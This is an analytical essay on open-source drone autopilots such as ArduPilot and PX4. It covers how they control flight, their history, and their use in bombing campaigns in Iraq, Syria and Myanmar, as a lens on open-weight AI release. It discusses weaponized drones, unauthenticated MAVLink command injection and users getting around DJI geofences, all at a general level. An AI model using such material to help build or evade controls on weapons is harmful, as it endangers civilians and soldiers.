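# What open-source drone autopilots teach about releasing dual-use AI openly

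## What a drone autopilot does and how free ones came about

A drone autopilot is software that keeps an uncrewed vehicle stable and steers it along a set route. Until the mid-2000s, aerospace companies made most of this software and sold it to governments as part of expensive military systems. Hobbyists, students and a few university laboratories then wrote their own and published the source code, so anyone could read it, change it and install it for free. The best known of these programs, ArduPilot and PX4, now steer survey aircraft, crop sprayers, rescue drones and small research submarines. They also steer weapons, and in June 2025 Ukraine used ArduPilot in Operation Spider's Web, a drone attack on five Russian air bases.

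Developers of AI models face a similar decision about whether to publish a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work. Once others have copied the weights, the developer cannot get them back, and most AI releases are too recent to show the long-term effects. Free autopilots have been available for nearly twenty years, long enough for armies and armed groups to start using them.

### How an autopilot holds a course

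A quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, tips over unless something adjusts its motors hundreds of times a second. The open-source autopilot ArduPilot does this with a chain of small tasks that run on a fixed schedule. Konapalli, Ben Othmane and colleagues traced the chain by reading the code and running it in a simulator (*Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework*, 2026).

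An autopilot starts with readings from several sensors. A gyroscope measures how fast the vehicle rotates, and an accelerometer measures how its speed changes. A barometer gives height from air pressure, a magnetometer gives heading, and a GPS receiver gives position. None of them is reliable alone. Gyroscope readings drift, a gust of wind can disturb the barometer, and GPS fixes arrive too infrequently to keep the vehicle balanced. So an estimator combines the readings into a best guess of the vehicle's position, velocity and attitude (which way it points and how far it leans).

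ArduPilot's estimator is an extended Kalman filter, a standard method from control engineering. It first predicts the vehicle's state from the motion sensors, then corrects the prediction whenever another measurement comes in. For a single quantity such as height, the correction is

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{prediction} + K \times (\text{measurement} - \text{prediction})$$

where $K$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the measurement gets noisier relative to the prediction. Suppose the filter predicts a height of 18.1 metres and the barometer gives 17.6. With $K$ at 0.2, the new estimate is 18.1 + 0.2 × (17.6 − 18.1), or 18.0 metres.

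The estimate then goes to four control loops, one inside another. Each loop compares the estimate with a target and passes its result to the next loop as a new target. The inner loops run faster because a quadcopter can lose its balance much sooner than it can drift off its route.

| Loop | Runs per second | What it compares with the target | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 50 | Where the vehicle is | A target velocity |
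| Velocity | 100 | How fast it moves, and in which direction | A target acceleration, converted to lean and thrust |
| Attitude | 400 | How far it leans and which way it points | A target rate of rotation |
| Rate | 400 | How fast it rotates | Corrections to the motors |

The calculation inside a loop starts from the error $e$, the target minus the estimate. A formula called PID, for proportional, integral and derivative, turns the error into a correction:

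$$\text{correction} = k_P \times e \;+\; k_I \times S \;+\; k_D \times \frac{e - e_{\text{prev}}}{\Delta t}$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the time between steps, $e_{\text{prev}}$ is the error one step earlier, and $S$ is the accumulated error, to which the software adds $e \times \Delta t$ at every step. Someone tunes the three gains, $k_P$, $k_I$ and $k_D$, to suit the vehicle. The proportional term grows with the error. The integral term adds up past errors, so it keeps growing if a steady wind or a heavy load holds the vehicle off its target. The derivative term responds to how quickly the error changes and reduces the correction as the vehicle nears its target, which helps prevent overshooting. ArduPilot adds a feed-forward term, proportional to the target itself, so that a planned movement can start before an error has built up. Engineers had used PID control in ships and factories for decades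 before anyone put it on a hobby drone.

If the drone is at 18.0 metres and its target is 20, the error is 2.0 metres. One step earlier, a fiftieth of a second ago, the error was 2.01 metres, so the gap is closing at half a metre per second. In this example, the drone has been too low for a little while, and its accumulated error is 3 metre-seconds. With gains of 1, 0.1 and 0.2, chosen for easy arithmetic, the proportional term is 2.0, the integral term is 0.3 and the derivative term is −0.1. The position loop adds these to set a target climb rate of 2.2 metres per second. The drone is climbing at only 0.5, so the velocity loop has an error of 1.7 and commands more thrust. A moment later, the calculation runs again with new readings.

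A quadcopter can push itself sideways only by leaning, so the software converts the required sideways acceleration into a lean angle. Leaning directs part of the rotors' thrust sideways, so the software also divides the throttle by the cosine of the angle to keep the vehicle from sinking. At a lean of 30 degrees, this raises the throttle by about 15 per cent.

The mission layer sits above the loops. The operator marks waypoints on a map, and the autopilot uses each in turn as its position target, moving to the next when the vehicle arrives. The flight mode determines where the target comes from. Auto mode takes it from the stored mission, and Guided mode takes it from live commands. Loiter holds the vehicle in place, and Return-to-Launch sends it back to its starting point. The mission layer also contains failsafes, which respond to events such as losing the radio link or crossing a geofence,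 a boundary the vehicle is meant to stay within.

An autopilot's calculations don't depend on the purpose of the flight. The integral term in its control loop compensates for extra weight whether the drone is carrying a camera or a grenade, and a waypoint is a pair of coordinates and a height whether it is above a maize field or a fuel depot.

The autopilot runs on a flight controller, a small circuit board with a processor and motion sensors. The operator plans the route and follows the flight in a ground station, a program such as Mission Planner or QGroundControl. The two communicate through MAVLink, a shared format for short messages. These messages carry routes and commands to the vehicle and bring back its position, its condition and a regular "heartbeat" that shows the link is working. Many boards and programs use MAVLink, so a user can swap one part and keep the rest. MAVLink has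 no encryption or authentication by default, as Konapalli and colleagues point out, so an outsider who can reach the link may be able to inject commands. In *Community Update*, a 2026 presentation, Roche, the general manager of the foundation behind PX4, listed message signing among the additions planned for PX4's next version.

### From Lego parts to a million vehicles

Aircraft carried gyroscopes long before hobbyists could afford them, and smartphones brought the price down. A phone contains a gyroscope, an accelerometer, a magnetometer and a GPS receiver, and Microsoft's *Smartphones sensors and the age of domestic drones* observes that an autopilot needs the same parts. Phone makers bought these sensors in enormous numbers, made as tiny mechanical structures on silicon chips (MEMS sensors). The Linux Foundation's *Dronecode Taking the Internet of Things to the Skies* also credits the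 phone market with cheap processors, cameras, radio modules and batteries. Juskalian writes in *Lorenz Meier, 32* that as late as 2008, most drone systems had still not adopted the motion sensors that phones used.

At least one free autopilot, Paparazzi, existed before the phone parts arrived. It began in 2003, and the École nationale de l'aviation civile, a French civil aviation academy, later developed it. It found the horizon with infrared detectors. The sky is colder than the ground, so a difference between the readings on either side of an aircraft shows that the aircraft is leaning. Its developers published the circuit designs along with the code. Paparazzi showed that a free autopilot could work, but it reached far fewer people than the projects that followed.

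The movement that made free autopilots popular began when Chris Anderson, then editor of the magazine *Wired*, tried and failed to interest his children in science. In 2007 he built a crude autopilot from a Lego robotics kit and put it in a model aeroplane. It flew, but badly, according to *The Ups and Downs of a Drone Startup* (Anderson, 2018), and his children went back to their video games. Anderson knew nothing about drones, so in May 2007 he set up a website, DIY Drones, mainly to "ask dumb questions in public". He described it that way seven years later, when the Dronecode Foundation was launched to coordinate the free drone projects. People who knew more about drones answered his questions, and members began to design electronics and write software together.

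One result was ArduPilot, named after Arduino, a cheap open circuit board popular with electronics hobbyists. In May 2008, *ArduPilot and other Arduino-based DIY Drones projects* (Mellis, 2008) reported a $110 system, GPS included, with the code and board files published. Anderson, in a post quoted in Postneo's *Arduino*, put that at a third of the price of Paparazzi. He designed ArduPilot with Jordi Muñoz, a young man from Tijuana he had met through the site, and sent him $500 for parts before they met in person. In 2009 the two founded 3D Robotics to sell the boards.

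The board went on sale in January 2009 and the first batch sold out in seven minutes, according to Make's *ArduPilot* (2009), though ArduPilot's own timeline dates its first board to May of that year. DIY Drones' *ArduPilot (Legacy) main page* records that the retailer SparkFun charged $24.95 for the original board. The software was free, but buyers also needed a GPS module, which Make priced at $60. The January version could navigate but could not keep an aeroplane level, so they needed a separate stabilising unit too, at $70. A working set therefore cost about $155, not including the aeroplane.

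The software improved quickly. According to ArduPilot's project history, volunteers rewrote it from scratch over the winter of 2009–10 and added two-way telemetry, the ability to circle a point, and an automatic return home. By April 2011 a multicopter had flown a fully autonomous mission. In 2012 the developers separated the flight code from board-specific details, which made it much easier to move ArduPilot to other makers' hardware. The first clone of a 3D Robotics board appeared that November, and from then on buyers did not need to deal with the company that had started the project.

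PX4 began at ETH Zurich, where Lorenz Meier, a master's student, wanted a drone that could navigate using cameras. He found nothing suitable to build on, so he recruited 14 fellow students to make the whole system. Auterion, the company he later co-founded, recounts that the team, named Pixhawk, won the indoor autonomy category of a European competition for small aircraft in 2009 and released its software as open source. The group also created MAVLink and QGroundControl, and ArduPilot soon adopted MAVLink. In 2011 the students discarded three years of flight code and electronics and started over. Their new flight software was PX4. The Pixhawk board, made with 3D Robotics, followed in 2013 and can run either PX4 or ArduPilot.

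Racing pilots fly FPV drones, small fast machines steered through a live view from the drone's own camera, and have little use for waypoints. Their software descends from MultiWii. According to QuadMeUp's *A brief history of a flight controller*, MultiWii's first users took the gyroscope out of a Nintendo Wii controller and wired it to an Arduino. MultiWii's best-known descendant is Betaflight. In its most common use, the pilot takes over the outer loops, using the sticks to set a target rate of rotation, and the software makes the drone rotate at that rate. The Betaflight project says it has the most users of any flight firmware in its sector, but gives no figure.

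Rough counts exist for the other projects. The abstract of a 2012 talk by Anderson put the number of DIY Drones aircraft in use at more than 10,000, each costing less than 1 per cent of an equivalent military drone. Two years later he said the platform had more than 100,000 users. ArduPilot now reports that its software is installed in over a million vehicles, with hobbyists the largest group of users. Roche gives the same figure for drones using the standards that PX4 and its sister projects maintain. The two totals must overlap, because ArduPilot vehicles also use MAVLink, one of those standards. Both are the projects' own estimates, and nobody could do much better, because people can copy free software without telling its developers, and users with something to hide are unlikely to tell them.

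The development effort is easier to measure because it happens in public. Open Hub, a site that tracks open-source projects, counted 248 contributors to ArduPilot in the year to October 2026. For PX4, the Dronecode Foundation's *2025 Annual Report* counts 651 contributors from 99 organisations, and more than 110 supported boards from over 40 manufacturers. Hobbyists no longer do all the work, and engineers at one company, Auterion, made a quarter of the year's contributions to the PX4 family.

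### Open licences, dual use and open weights

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, change, use and pass on, for any purpose. Licences differ in what they require of people who pass on a changed version. ArduPilot uses version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), a copyleft licence, which means that anyone who distributes a modified ArduPilot, alone or inside a product, must give the recipients the modified source code and the same freedoms. PX4 uses the BSD licence, a permissive licence that lets a company build a product on PX4, improve the code and keep its improvements secret.

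Anderson chose the GPL for ArduPilot because the volunteers believed it would make users give something back. By 2018 he considered that choice a mistake, because companies avoided the code for fear of having to reveal their own. He moved his support to PX4. (Dronecode and ArduPilot had separated in 2016.) Anderson overstated the GPL's requirements when he told his audience that anyone who changes GPL software must publish the change. The obligation applies only when someone passes a copy on. A military workshop that alters ArduPilot for its own drones and gives the result to nobody else need not publish its changes. Neither ArduPilot's licence nor PX4's bars use in weapons, because a licence that ruled out particular uses would not meet the definition of open source.

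Technology is dual-use when it has both civilian and military uses or, more broadly, both harmless and harmful ones. Autopilots were clearly dual-use from the start. Anderson found that regulators treated them as cruise-missile controllers, and he liked to say that he and his children had weaponised Lego. AI models are dual-use in the broader sense. A model that finds security flaws in software can help both the people who repair them and the people who use them to break in.

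Drone and AI developers publish different things, and attitude control on drones offers a small example of the difference. Koch, Mancuso and Bestavros (2019) wrote in *Neuroflight* that attitude control still relied mostly on PID, which they replaced with a neural network trained in simulation. PX4 now has an experimental mode that also uses a neural network. Someone who opens the code of a PID controller can find the three gains and explain what each one does. A neural network's behavior depends on its weights, a long list of numbers set by training rather than by a programmer, and reading them explains very little.

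Large AI models store what they have learned in the same way, on a much larger scale. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. The developer may withhold the training data and code, which prevents outsiders from rebuilding the model or tracing how it came to behave as it does. The licence may also forbid certain uses, in which case the model is not open source in the strict sense. Anyone with the weights can still fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour, just as a programmer with ArduPilot's source code can rewrite a flight mode, and both can do so without the original developer's knowledge.

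The free code accounts for at most part of what small drones have since done in war. The phone industry had made the sensors cheap, the control theory was in textbooks, and finished drones were on sale. DJI, a Shenzhen company whose flight software is closed, improved its products so fast that the price of a consumer drone fell from $1,300 to $500 in nine months, by Anderson's account, and 3D Robotics gave up making hardware. A fighter who needed a flying camera could buy one. In debates about AI, "marginal risk" means the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. For drones, the same measure is what published autopilot code let each army or armed group do that it could not have done with cheap parts and a shop-bought drone.

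## The Islamic State and Syrian armed groups: bought drones and home-built ones

The Islamic State, the jihadist group that declared a caliphate across parts of Syria and Iraq in 2014, was the first armed group to bomb its enemies with small drones on a large scale. It had flown them for about two years before that. A video it released in August 2014 gave the first evidence that it owned a DJI Phantom, a ready-to-fly consumer quadcopter, according to the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Drones in Iraq and Syria* (2016). Its fighters used drones to film propaganda, correct mortar fire and guide suicide drivers through city streets.

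The first deaths came in October 2016. Kurdish soldiers in Iraq brought down one of the group's drones and took it back to their base, where a bomb hidden inside killed two of them. In January 2017 the group published a video of drones dropping small munitions on soldiers and vehicles.

The campaign grew quickly. Rassler (2018), in *The Islamic State and Drones*, dates its peak to the spring of 2017, during the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul, when the group carried out between 60 and more than 100 bombing attacks a month across Iraq and Syria. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US special operations forces, recalled a 24-hour period with 70 drones in the air. At one point 12 were overhead, and the troops below could respond only with small arms. In June a fighter near Raqqa, in Syria, told French journalists to expect 15 or 16 bombings that day. Reported sightings then fell sharply,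 to seven in all of September.

The bombs were small, and military officials believed they had killed more than a dozen people. Many more were hurt. In February 2017 a surgeon in Mosul estimated that his hospital alone was receiving at least ten people a day with drone injuries. One resident said nobody could leave the house without checking the sky. The Pentagon started a $700 million programme to counter small drones, while the Islamic State spent thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment, according to files from Mosul.

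### How the group got its drones

Paterson and Khalil (2026) judge in *The ungoverned sky* that the armed drones required minimal technical expertise. It was harder to get enough drones into a war zone and convert them at a steady rate.

Rassler counts purchases from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries, a total that combines two sets of evidence about different goods. Nine of the companies, in the United States and Canada, sold equipment to a network run by two Bangladeshi brothers, Siful Haque Sujan and Ataul Haque Sobuj, who used technology firms in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain as cover. On one day in March 2015, Sujan placed the same $1,376 order for drone parts 12 times with one company, all for delivery to Sanliurfa in Turkey, about an hour's drive from a Syrian border town that the Islamic State held. The sales appear to have been legal. Rassler, who corresponded with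 an FBI agent about the case, reports that this equipment is believed to have gone into a project to counter American drones, so it may have had little to do with the bombing.

The other seven companies sold finished drones and operated from Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons found in war zones, identified them from the serial numbers of nine captured quadcopters. A buyer got one through an Indian website in August 2016. Someone activated it that November, apparently in Britain, and investigators found it soon afterwards in Tal Afar, in northern Iraq. None of the seven sellers appears among the brothers' nine, which suggests that the group had several supply networks or changed them over time.

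An air strike killed Sujan in December 2015, and police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested several of his associates within days. According to Spanish police, Sobuj rebuilt the business in Spain under another name and kept sending drones and components until they arrested him in September 2017.

The group also had cities, factories and a bureaucracy. It ran its drone work much as it ran its production of rockets and mortars, under a central committee that set standards and collected paperwork. The Combating Terrorism Center (2017), a research institute at the US Military Academy, analysed 21 captured documents from 2015. They include copies of a four-page form on which crews recorded the type of mission, the people involved, the route and whether the flight succeeded. The form's printed options included "bombing" a year before the first deaths.

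### Finished quadcopters and home-built aeroplanes

A Phantom, which The National priced at a little over $800, comes with its autopilot installed. The software is closed, but the buyer doesn't need to see or change the code. The drone keeps itself level and uses GPS to hold its position, so the pilot can watch the ground through the camera. Bellingcat's *Death From Above* examined the 20 strikes in the January 2017 video and concluded that every operational one appeared to come from a hovering drone. The video also showed a fixed-wing model, the Skywalker X8, but a fixed-wing drone cannot stop over its target, so it is poorly suited to accurate bombing.

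For most of the bombing campaign, the group attached weapons to closed-source consumer drones that already had stabilisation, navigation and a camera. Free autopilot code therefore added almost no risk in these attacks.

Fixed-wing aircraft had a longer range. The captured purchase lists include requests for model aeroplane bodies but, to the researchers' surprise, no requests for quadcopters. One flight report records a SkyHunter aeroplane about eight kilometres from its launch point. These airframes come without an autopilot. The builder can steer the aircraft by radio or fit a flight controller, and it is often impossible to tell which the group did.

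Conflict Armament Research's investigators entered a drone workshop in Ramadi, in western Iraq, in February 2016 and found plywood fuselages, styrofoam wings and a gyroscope from a Turkish distributor. The gyroscope suggests that the builders were working on navigation or stabilisation. But the investigators found no controllers, cameras or propulsion systems, according to Popular Science's *What We Know About ISIS's Scratch-built Drones*. They therefore could not tell what the finished aircraft would have carried, let alone what software it would have run.

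In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, Righetti and Boulanin (2026) write that armed groups "like the Islamic State" have for almost a decade misused consumer drones and open-source software "like QGround", in part to counter no-fly zones. They presumably mean QGroundControl, the PX4 team's ground-station software. It needs a compatible autopilot on the aircraft, so if the claim is right, the drones probably ran PX4, ArduPilot or something similar.

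The claim is plausible, but it is a single sentence that doesn't specify an aircraft, date or attack, and it is based on two earlier reports. One of these, ICCT's *A Comparative Study of Non-State Violent Drone use in the Middle East*, covers Hezbollah, Hamas, the Houthis and the Kurdistan Workers' Party as well as the Islamic State, so any of these groups could have used the software.

The remaining evidence is ambiguous. The group's flight form had a space for waypoint coordinates, which could have served either an autopilot following a stored route or a pilot steering by hand. The Combating Terrorism Center's analysis does not mention autopilot software. Rassler wrote in 2018 that he knew of no demonstrated case of the group using pre-programmed drones. Investigators would have had trouble finding one, because they reconstructed the supply chain from serial numbers, receipts and payment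 records, which a free download does not leave.

### Thirteen aircraft over Khmeimim and Tartus

On the night of 5 January 2018, 13 home-built fixed-wing drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Ten approached the Khmeimim air base and three the naval facility at Tartus, according to a Russian defence ministry statement in The War Zone's *Russia Says January 5th Attack On Its Syrian Air Base* (2018). The ministry said that its anti-aircraft systems destroyed seven and its electronic warfare units took control of the other six, three of which exploded when they touched the ground. It reported no casualties or damage.

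An analyst quoted by the NZ Herald thought the captured aircraft were made of plywood and had lawnmower-type engines. Yet the ministry said they had flown more than 50 kilometres under satellite guidance and could have flown about 100. By comparison, a Phantom 4 has a maximum radio range of a little over five kilometres.

Unlike the quadcopters over Mosul, these aircraft followed stored routes. Major General Alexander Novikov, who headed drone development for the Russian general staff, displayed maps of the routes, which he said came from data on the captured machines. The ministry also listed pressure sensors and servos for controlling altitude, which are standard on aeroplanes with autopilots.

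Novikov argued that militants could not have built such aircraft without help from a more advanced country. The War Zone's *Russia Offers New Details About Syrian Mass Drone Attack* reports his reasons. He said that assembling the aircraft required scientific knowledge and practical experience, that the coordinates stored on board were more accurate than those on the internet, and that the bombs contained PETN, an explosive that no improvised workshop could produce. He named a Ukrainian factory as one source of PETN.

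Bellingcat disagreed about the parts, concluding in an assessment quoted in VOA's *Who Was Behind the Drone Attack on a Russian Air Force Base* that the builders could have obtained all the materials by "relatively local means". It considered only the GPS antenna advanced, and most consumer drones have one. The Daily Beast found nearly identical aircraft for sale on the messaging service Telegram, so the attackers may not have had to build their own.

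Novikov's other arguments were no stronger. He released no coordinates for anyone to check. Armies and mining companies worldwide use PETN. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking group, found that the factory he had named does not make explosives. The Moscow Times later quoted another Russian official, Fomin, as saying that an American patrol aircraft had "manually steered" the drones. Fomin's account is hard to reconcile with the pre-programmed routes on Novikov's maps.

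Russia also had a motive to exaggerate the attackers' resources. Officials had blamed mortars for an attack on Khmeimim on 31 December, but the Wall Street Journal reported that militants had used drones in that attack too. According to DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar* (2018), the newspaper saw the two attacks as a sign that the Russian military was unprepared, and its unnamed source thought Novikov's briefings served largely to deflect attention.

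Bellingcat's assessment implies that the attackers could have obtained the parts without a state sponsor, but it does not rule out that someone with outside training helped assemble the drones. No group claimed the attack in the following days. Russia said the drones were launched from a village in opposition-held Idlib province. MEMRI's *Syria Used As International 'Lab' For Military Drone Development And Tactics* (2022) lists Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group powerful in Idlib, as a drone user, but many groups operated in the province.

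None of these accounts identifies the autopilot. It could have run free code, since ArduPilot had been steering model aeroplanes between waypoints for nine years. But hobby suppliers also sold closed autopilots for model aeroplanes, so the stored routes alone are not evidence of open software. Even so, published code is much more likely to have made a difference at Khmeimim than at Mosul, because a shop-bought quadcopter could not have flown the distance, and writing a reliable autopilot from scratch is much harder than building a plywood airframe.

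### DJI's hold on drones it had sold

Vendor control means that a maker keeps some power over a product after selling it, through built-in restrictions, software updates or compulsory registration. DJI's mattered most because the company held 70 per cent of the consumer drone market in 2015.

DJI's main tool was a no-fly system. The drone compared its GPS position with a map of zones and, depending on the zone, either warned the pilot or would not take off or enter. The system always allowed exceptions. Fortune (2015) reported that owners with verified accounts could unlock some restricted areas themselves, and that DJI's staff considered requests to open others.

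At the end of February 2017, as Iraqi forces advanced on western Mosul, DJI added geofencing zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria without announcing them. Kevin Finisterre, an engineer at a counter-drone company, noticed the change, and reports followed in April, including Engadget's *DJI grounded its drones in Iraq and Syria to lock out extremists* (2017). DJI told IBTimes UK that it had never meant its geofencing to "thwart people who want to misuse our products". In Vice's *Why Is Drone Manufacturer DJI Trying to Fight ISIS?*, DJI spokesman Adam Lisberg called the geofencing "an advisory system". He would not say whether a government had asked for the zones.

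The company still tightened its controls. In May 2017 it announced that owners would have to log in and activate their drones. Anyone who did not would lose the live camera view and could fly no more than 50 metres away and 30 metres up. Some users had got round its limits, and by August it had issued an update to stop them (Murison, 2017, *DJI Issues Firmware Update to Prevent Hackers Evading Geo*). Rassler relays a press account that Islamic State crews got round a no-fly zone over Mosul, though he was unsure how well their methods worked.

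Vendor control also depends on what the vendor wants. In April 2022 DJI suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine. This affected its future sales, but drones already in the two countries kept flying, and resellers elsewhere could still supply more. In January 2025 DJI stopped blocking its drones from flying over airports and military bases in the United States. Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* quotes the company as saying that this put "control back in the hands of the drone operators".

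### What the limits may have delayed

The Islamic State bombed people for months with quadcopters that ran closed software, much of it from DJI, which could restrict its products remotely. Closed code did not prevent this misuse, but it is harder to tell whether DJI's limits reduced it.

The timing of the attacks is limited evidence of what the zones did. Rassler places the peak of the campaign in the spring, after the zones appeared, but the press reports he cites for the monthly attack figures date from earlier in February, before DJI acted. The fighter's account from near Raqqa is more useful because it describes constant bombing in June, about four months after the change, though he did not say who had made the drones.

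By September the bombing had nearly stopped. DJI had announced its activation rule in May, before the decline, and had issued its update against evasion by August, so both may have contributed. But the Islamic State also lost Mosul in July, and over the summer American aircraft destroyed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools, and killed eight commanders said to be responsible for obtaining, arming or distributing drones. The United States and its partners were also bringing in countermeasures such as jamming, which drowns out the radio or satellite signals a drone depends on. Nobody has separated the effects of these changes. The loss of territory probably mattered most, because the workshops and training had depended on it. Sangwan (2026), in *Modern Warfare*, describes how the group's supporters afterwards moved their technical teaching online.

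DJI's limits could still have slowed the group. Crews had to find a drone that the zones did not stop or someone who could get past them, and the least skilled may have managed neither. There is no sign that the limits drove the group to build its own aircraft; it was already asking for airframes in 2015. As Engadget pointed out, DJI had no control over those home-built machines.

DJI also acted late, restricting flights over most of the war zone two and a half years after the Islamic State showed that it had a Phantom. By then, the group had suppliers, trained pilots and a production system. Earlier and stricter limits might have achieved more, but they would also have hindered journalists, who had good reasons to fly in Iraq and Syria, and Iraqi forces, who had begun to copy the Islamic State by dropping bombs from small drones.

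A free autopilot has no vendor to try any of this. ArduPilot has geofences, but its users draw them, and nobody can add one to a copy that is already flying or require its owner to log in. Rassler instead favoured more effort to stop selected dual-use goods from reaching war zones. Governments have since pursued that approach through sanctions and controls on parts, and it does not depend on whether the software is open or closed.

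## Myanmar's rebels: a fast gain and its loss

Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government in February 2021 and killed more than 500 people while crushing the protests that followed. Many young people then took up arms. Some joined ethnic armed groups that had fought the state for decades, and others formed new militias, known as People's Defence Forces. Most of the newcomers had few guns and little ammunition. *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026) describes an army of 350,000 people that was larger and better armed than all its opponents combined and was the only side with aircraft.

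*The war from the sky* (2025), by ACLED, a research group that records political violence worldwide, dates the resistance's first known drone attack to December 2021. That month a militia posted a video of a DJI Phantom carrying a small bomb. Bellingcat's *Myanmar's Rebels Get Resourceful With Improvised Drones* compared the tactic with the Islamic State's. Richard Horsey of the International Crisis Group told Bellingcat that such drones would not win the war, but that the videos could lift morale and bring in donations.

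### Farm drones and home-built aeroplanes

The rebels began with drones they could buy. Their main bombers became Chinese crop-spraying drones, which farmers in Myanmar already used. Most had six rotors, and they could lift far more than a camera drone. In October 2023, after months of buying drones in bulk from Chinese shops, three ethnic armies launched Operation 1027, an offensive in the north-east. Arnold estimates that they dropped more than 20,000 bombs. The Standard's *Era of drones gets the drop on Myanmar* reports that the leader of Myanmar's military, Min Aung Hlaing, put the number at 25,000 and admitted that the barrages had forced his troops to retreat.

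Other groups built their own aircraft. Geopolitical Monitor's *An Inside View into Drone Warfare in Myanmar* describes a jungle workshop in Karenni State, near the Thai border, run by a 27-year-old former IT worker who calls himself 3D. His team learned from YouTube tutorials and online plans, and sometimes copied finished drones. The army had cut off the state's electricity and internet, so the team used solar chargers and Starlink satellite terminals and did most of their research on phones. A spare part could take five months to arrive through the jungle, so they 3D-printed what they could.

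The rebels also took ideas from the war in Ukraine. The Diplomat's *The Impact of Technological Weapons in the Myanmar Conflict* reports that they modelled one 3D-printed aircraft, the Liberator, on a Ukrainian drone called the Punisher. Groups also taught one another. According to ACLED, one group, Shar Htoo Waw, trained drone units and gave them materials.

The militias had help from people as well as from the internet. In 2022 a sceptic quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Drones level playing field for Myanmar’s armed opposition against powerful military* thought the bomb triggers were too difficult for the militias to have managed alone. The Diplomat later reported that experts abroad had helped develop the drones and that Myanmar's diaspora had helped pay for them.

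Home-built aeroplanes could reach places that farm drones could not. 3D gave his bombers a range of up to five kilometres, while an engineer in the same force told Nikkei's *In Pictures* that its drones could fly 30 to 40 kilometres. In April 2024 rebels sent as many as 29 drones of their own design against the capital, Naypyidaw, according to Chen's *Myanmar Rebels Send Attack UAS To Capital*. The army said it shot down seven.

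### What software the drones ran

The DJI drones flew on DJI's closed autopilot, and farm drones also come with a flight controller installed. The only controller brand on record is from an army drone. A resistance fighter told Reuters that his unit had brought down one marked "Boying", the name of a Chinese company that makes flight controllers for farm drones.

The best evidence about software comes from the Karenni drone unit. Nikkei photographed a fighter checking "flight control software" on a computer, and Patrick, the unit's leader at the time, said his team had extended its drones' range by rewriting their piloting program. An engineer explained that commercial drones often have limits to comply with national radio rules, so the team may have been removing a manufacturer's restrictions from a closed product, as the Islamic State's crews reportedly did. The engineer also said the team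 used "open-source information" and asked for help on online forums, but "open-source" here means only that the information was public.

None of these accounts mentions ArduPilot, PX4 or another free autopilot. Some groups probably used one, because an aeroplane that flies 30 kilometres probably needs an autopilot, and free code would have been an obvious choice for a team with little money. But the rebels did most of their bombing with farm drones, which did not need the free code. Published designs and tutorials made a clearer difference, because they let people with no military training build and repair aircraft.

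### How ACLED counted the strikes

ACLED's study, written by Su Mon Thant and published in July 2025, draws on the group's records and on 17 interviews with resistance members, army defectors, journalists and analysts. It counts events rather than individual strikes, so several drones hitting the same place on the same day count as one event. If a drone strikes during active fighting, ACLED records a battle and no separate drone event.

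DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025) gives ACLED's figures for two months, which appear here with the study's totals.

| Period | Resistance drone events | Army drone events |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Over 130 | 5 or 6 |
| February 2025 | Under 40 | Nearly 50 |
| Total to mid-2025 | Over 2,100, in more than 600 places | Over 570, in at least 340 places |

The army's monthly count first exceeded the rebels' in February 2025. Since January 2024, the army's count had risen by about 44 and the rebels' had fallen by more than 90, so the rebels' decline accounted for about two-thirds of the change in the gap between them.

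The count probably exaggerates how early that decline began. It fell sharply from the start of 2024, yet Arnold writes that resistance groups captured nearly a hundred towns in the first eight months of that year, with drones supporting their offensives. ACLED would have filed many of those strikes under battles, which the count leaves out, and the omission could be large. ZMINA's *Drone arms race intensifies in Asia Pacific* reports 4,700 drone attacks in Myanmar, of which 1,688, more than a third, took place in battles. Operation 1027 also came in two phases, in late 2023 and mid-2024, and the rebels had less reason to fly drones between them.

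Fighters' accounts from mid-2025 agreed with the numbers. 3D told DW that jammers were badly disrupting his drones and that Chinese restrictions had made it "really, really hard" to buy or build more.

### Jammers and Chinese export limits

A jammed drone may crash, fly home or hover until its battery runs out. In November 2023 the army jammed a rebel drone over the town of Muse. The drone and its bomb fell on a monastery, destroying the building and injuring a novice monk.

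The army owned some jammers before Operation 1027, but too few to stop the rebels. During 2024 it bought better ones from China and Russia and distributed them widely. By mid-2025 almost all its major bases had jammers that had a range of up to 1,000 metres and covered more radio channels than most rebel drones could use. Soldiers carried portable ones into the field. ACLED interviewed a small rebel group in the central Sagaing region that had gone back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones to jamming.

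The Diplomat reported in March 2025 that resistance fighters had managed to get past the jammers. This report and ACLED's account can both be right because the groups differed so much in wealth. ACLED found that the Kachin Independence Army, a large ethnic force in the north, could overcome jamming while smaller groups could not. 3D said that some drones would always get through if enough flew at once on different signals, but few groups had drones to spare.

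In September 2024 the army's government asked China to stop drones, parts and other dual-use goods from reaching the resistance. Arnold dates China's clampdown, which added to its general export rules for drones, to that November. China wanted to prevent the army's collapse, and it was also pressing the ethnic armies on its border to stop fighting. *Too Little, Too Late* (Abuza and Nyein Nyein Thant Aung, 2025) describes how China cut off electricity and internet service along the border and closed the crossings to trade.

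The price of a farm drone rose from the equivalent of $3,000 in 2023 to about $6,250 by 2025, an expert told ACLED. The export limits explain only part of that rise. The border closures also forced smugglers onto longer routes, and Myanmar's currency had lost much of its value.

Jamming explains the rebels' losses better than the restrictions do, and only jamming could have affected them for most of 2024. The count began to fall before China had received the army's request. From November, the restrictions also made it harder to replace the drones that jamming destroyed. Seven new farm drones would have cost $21,000 in 2023 and almost $44,000 in 2025.

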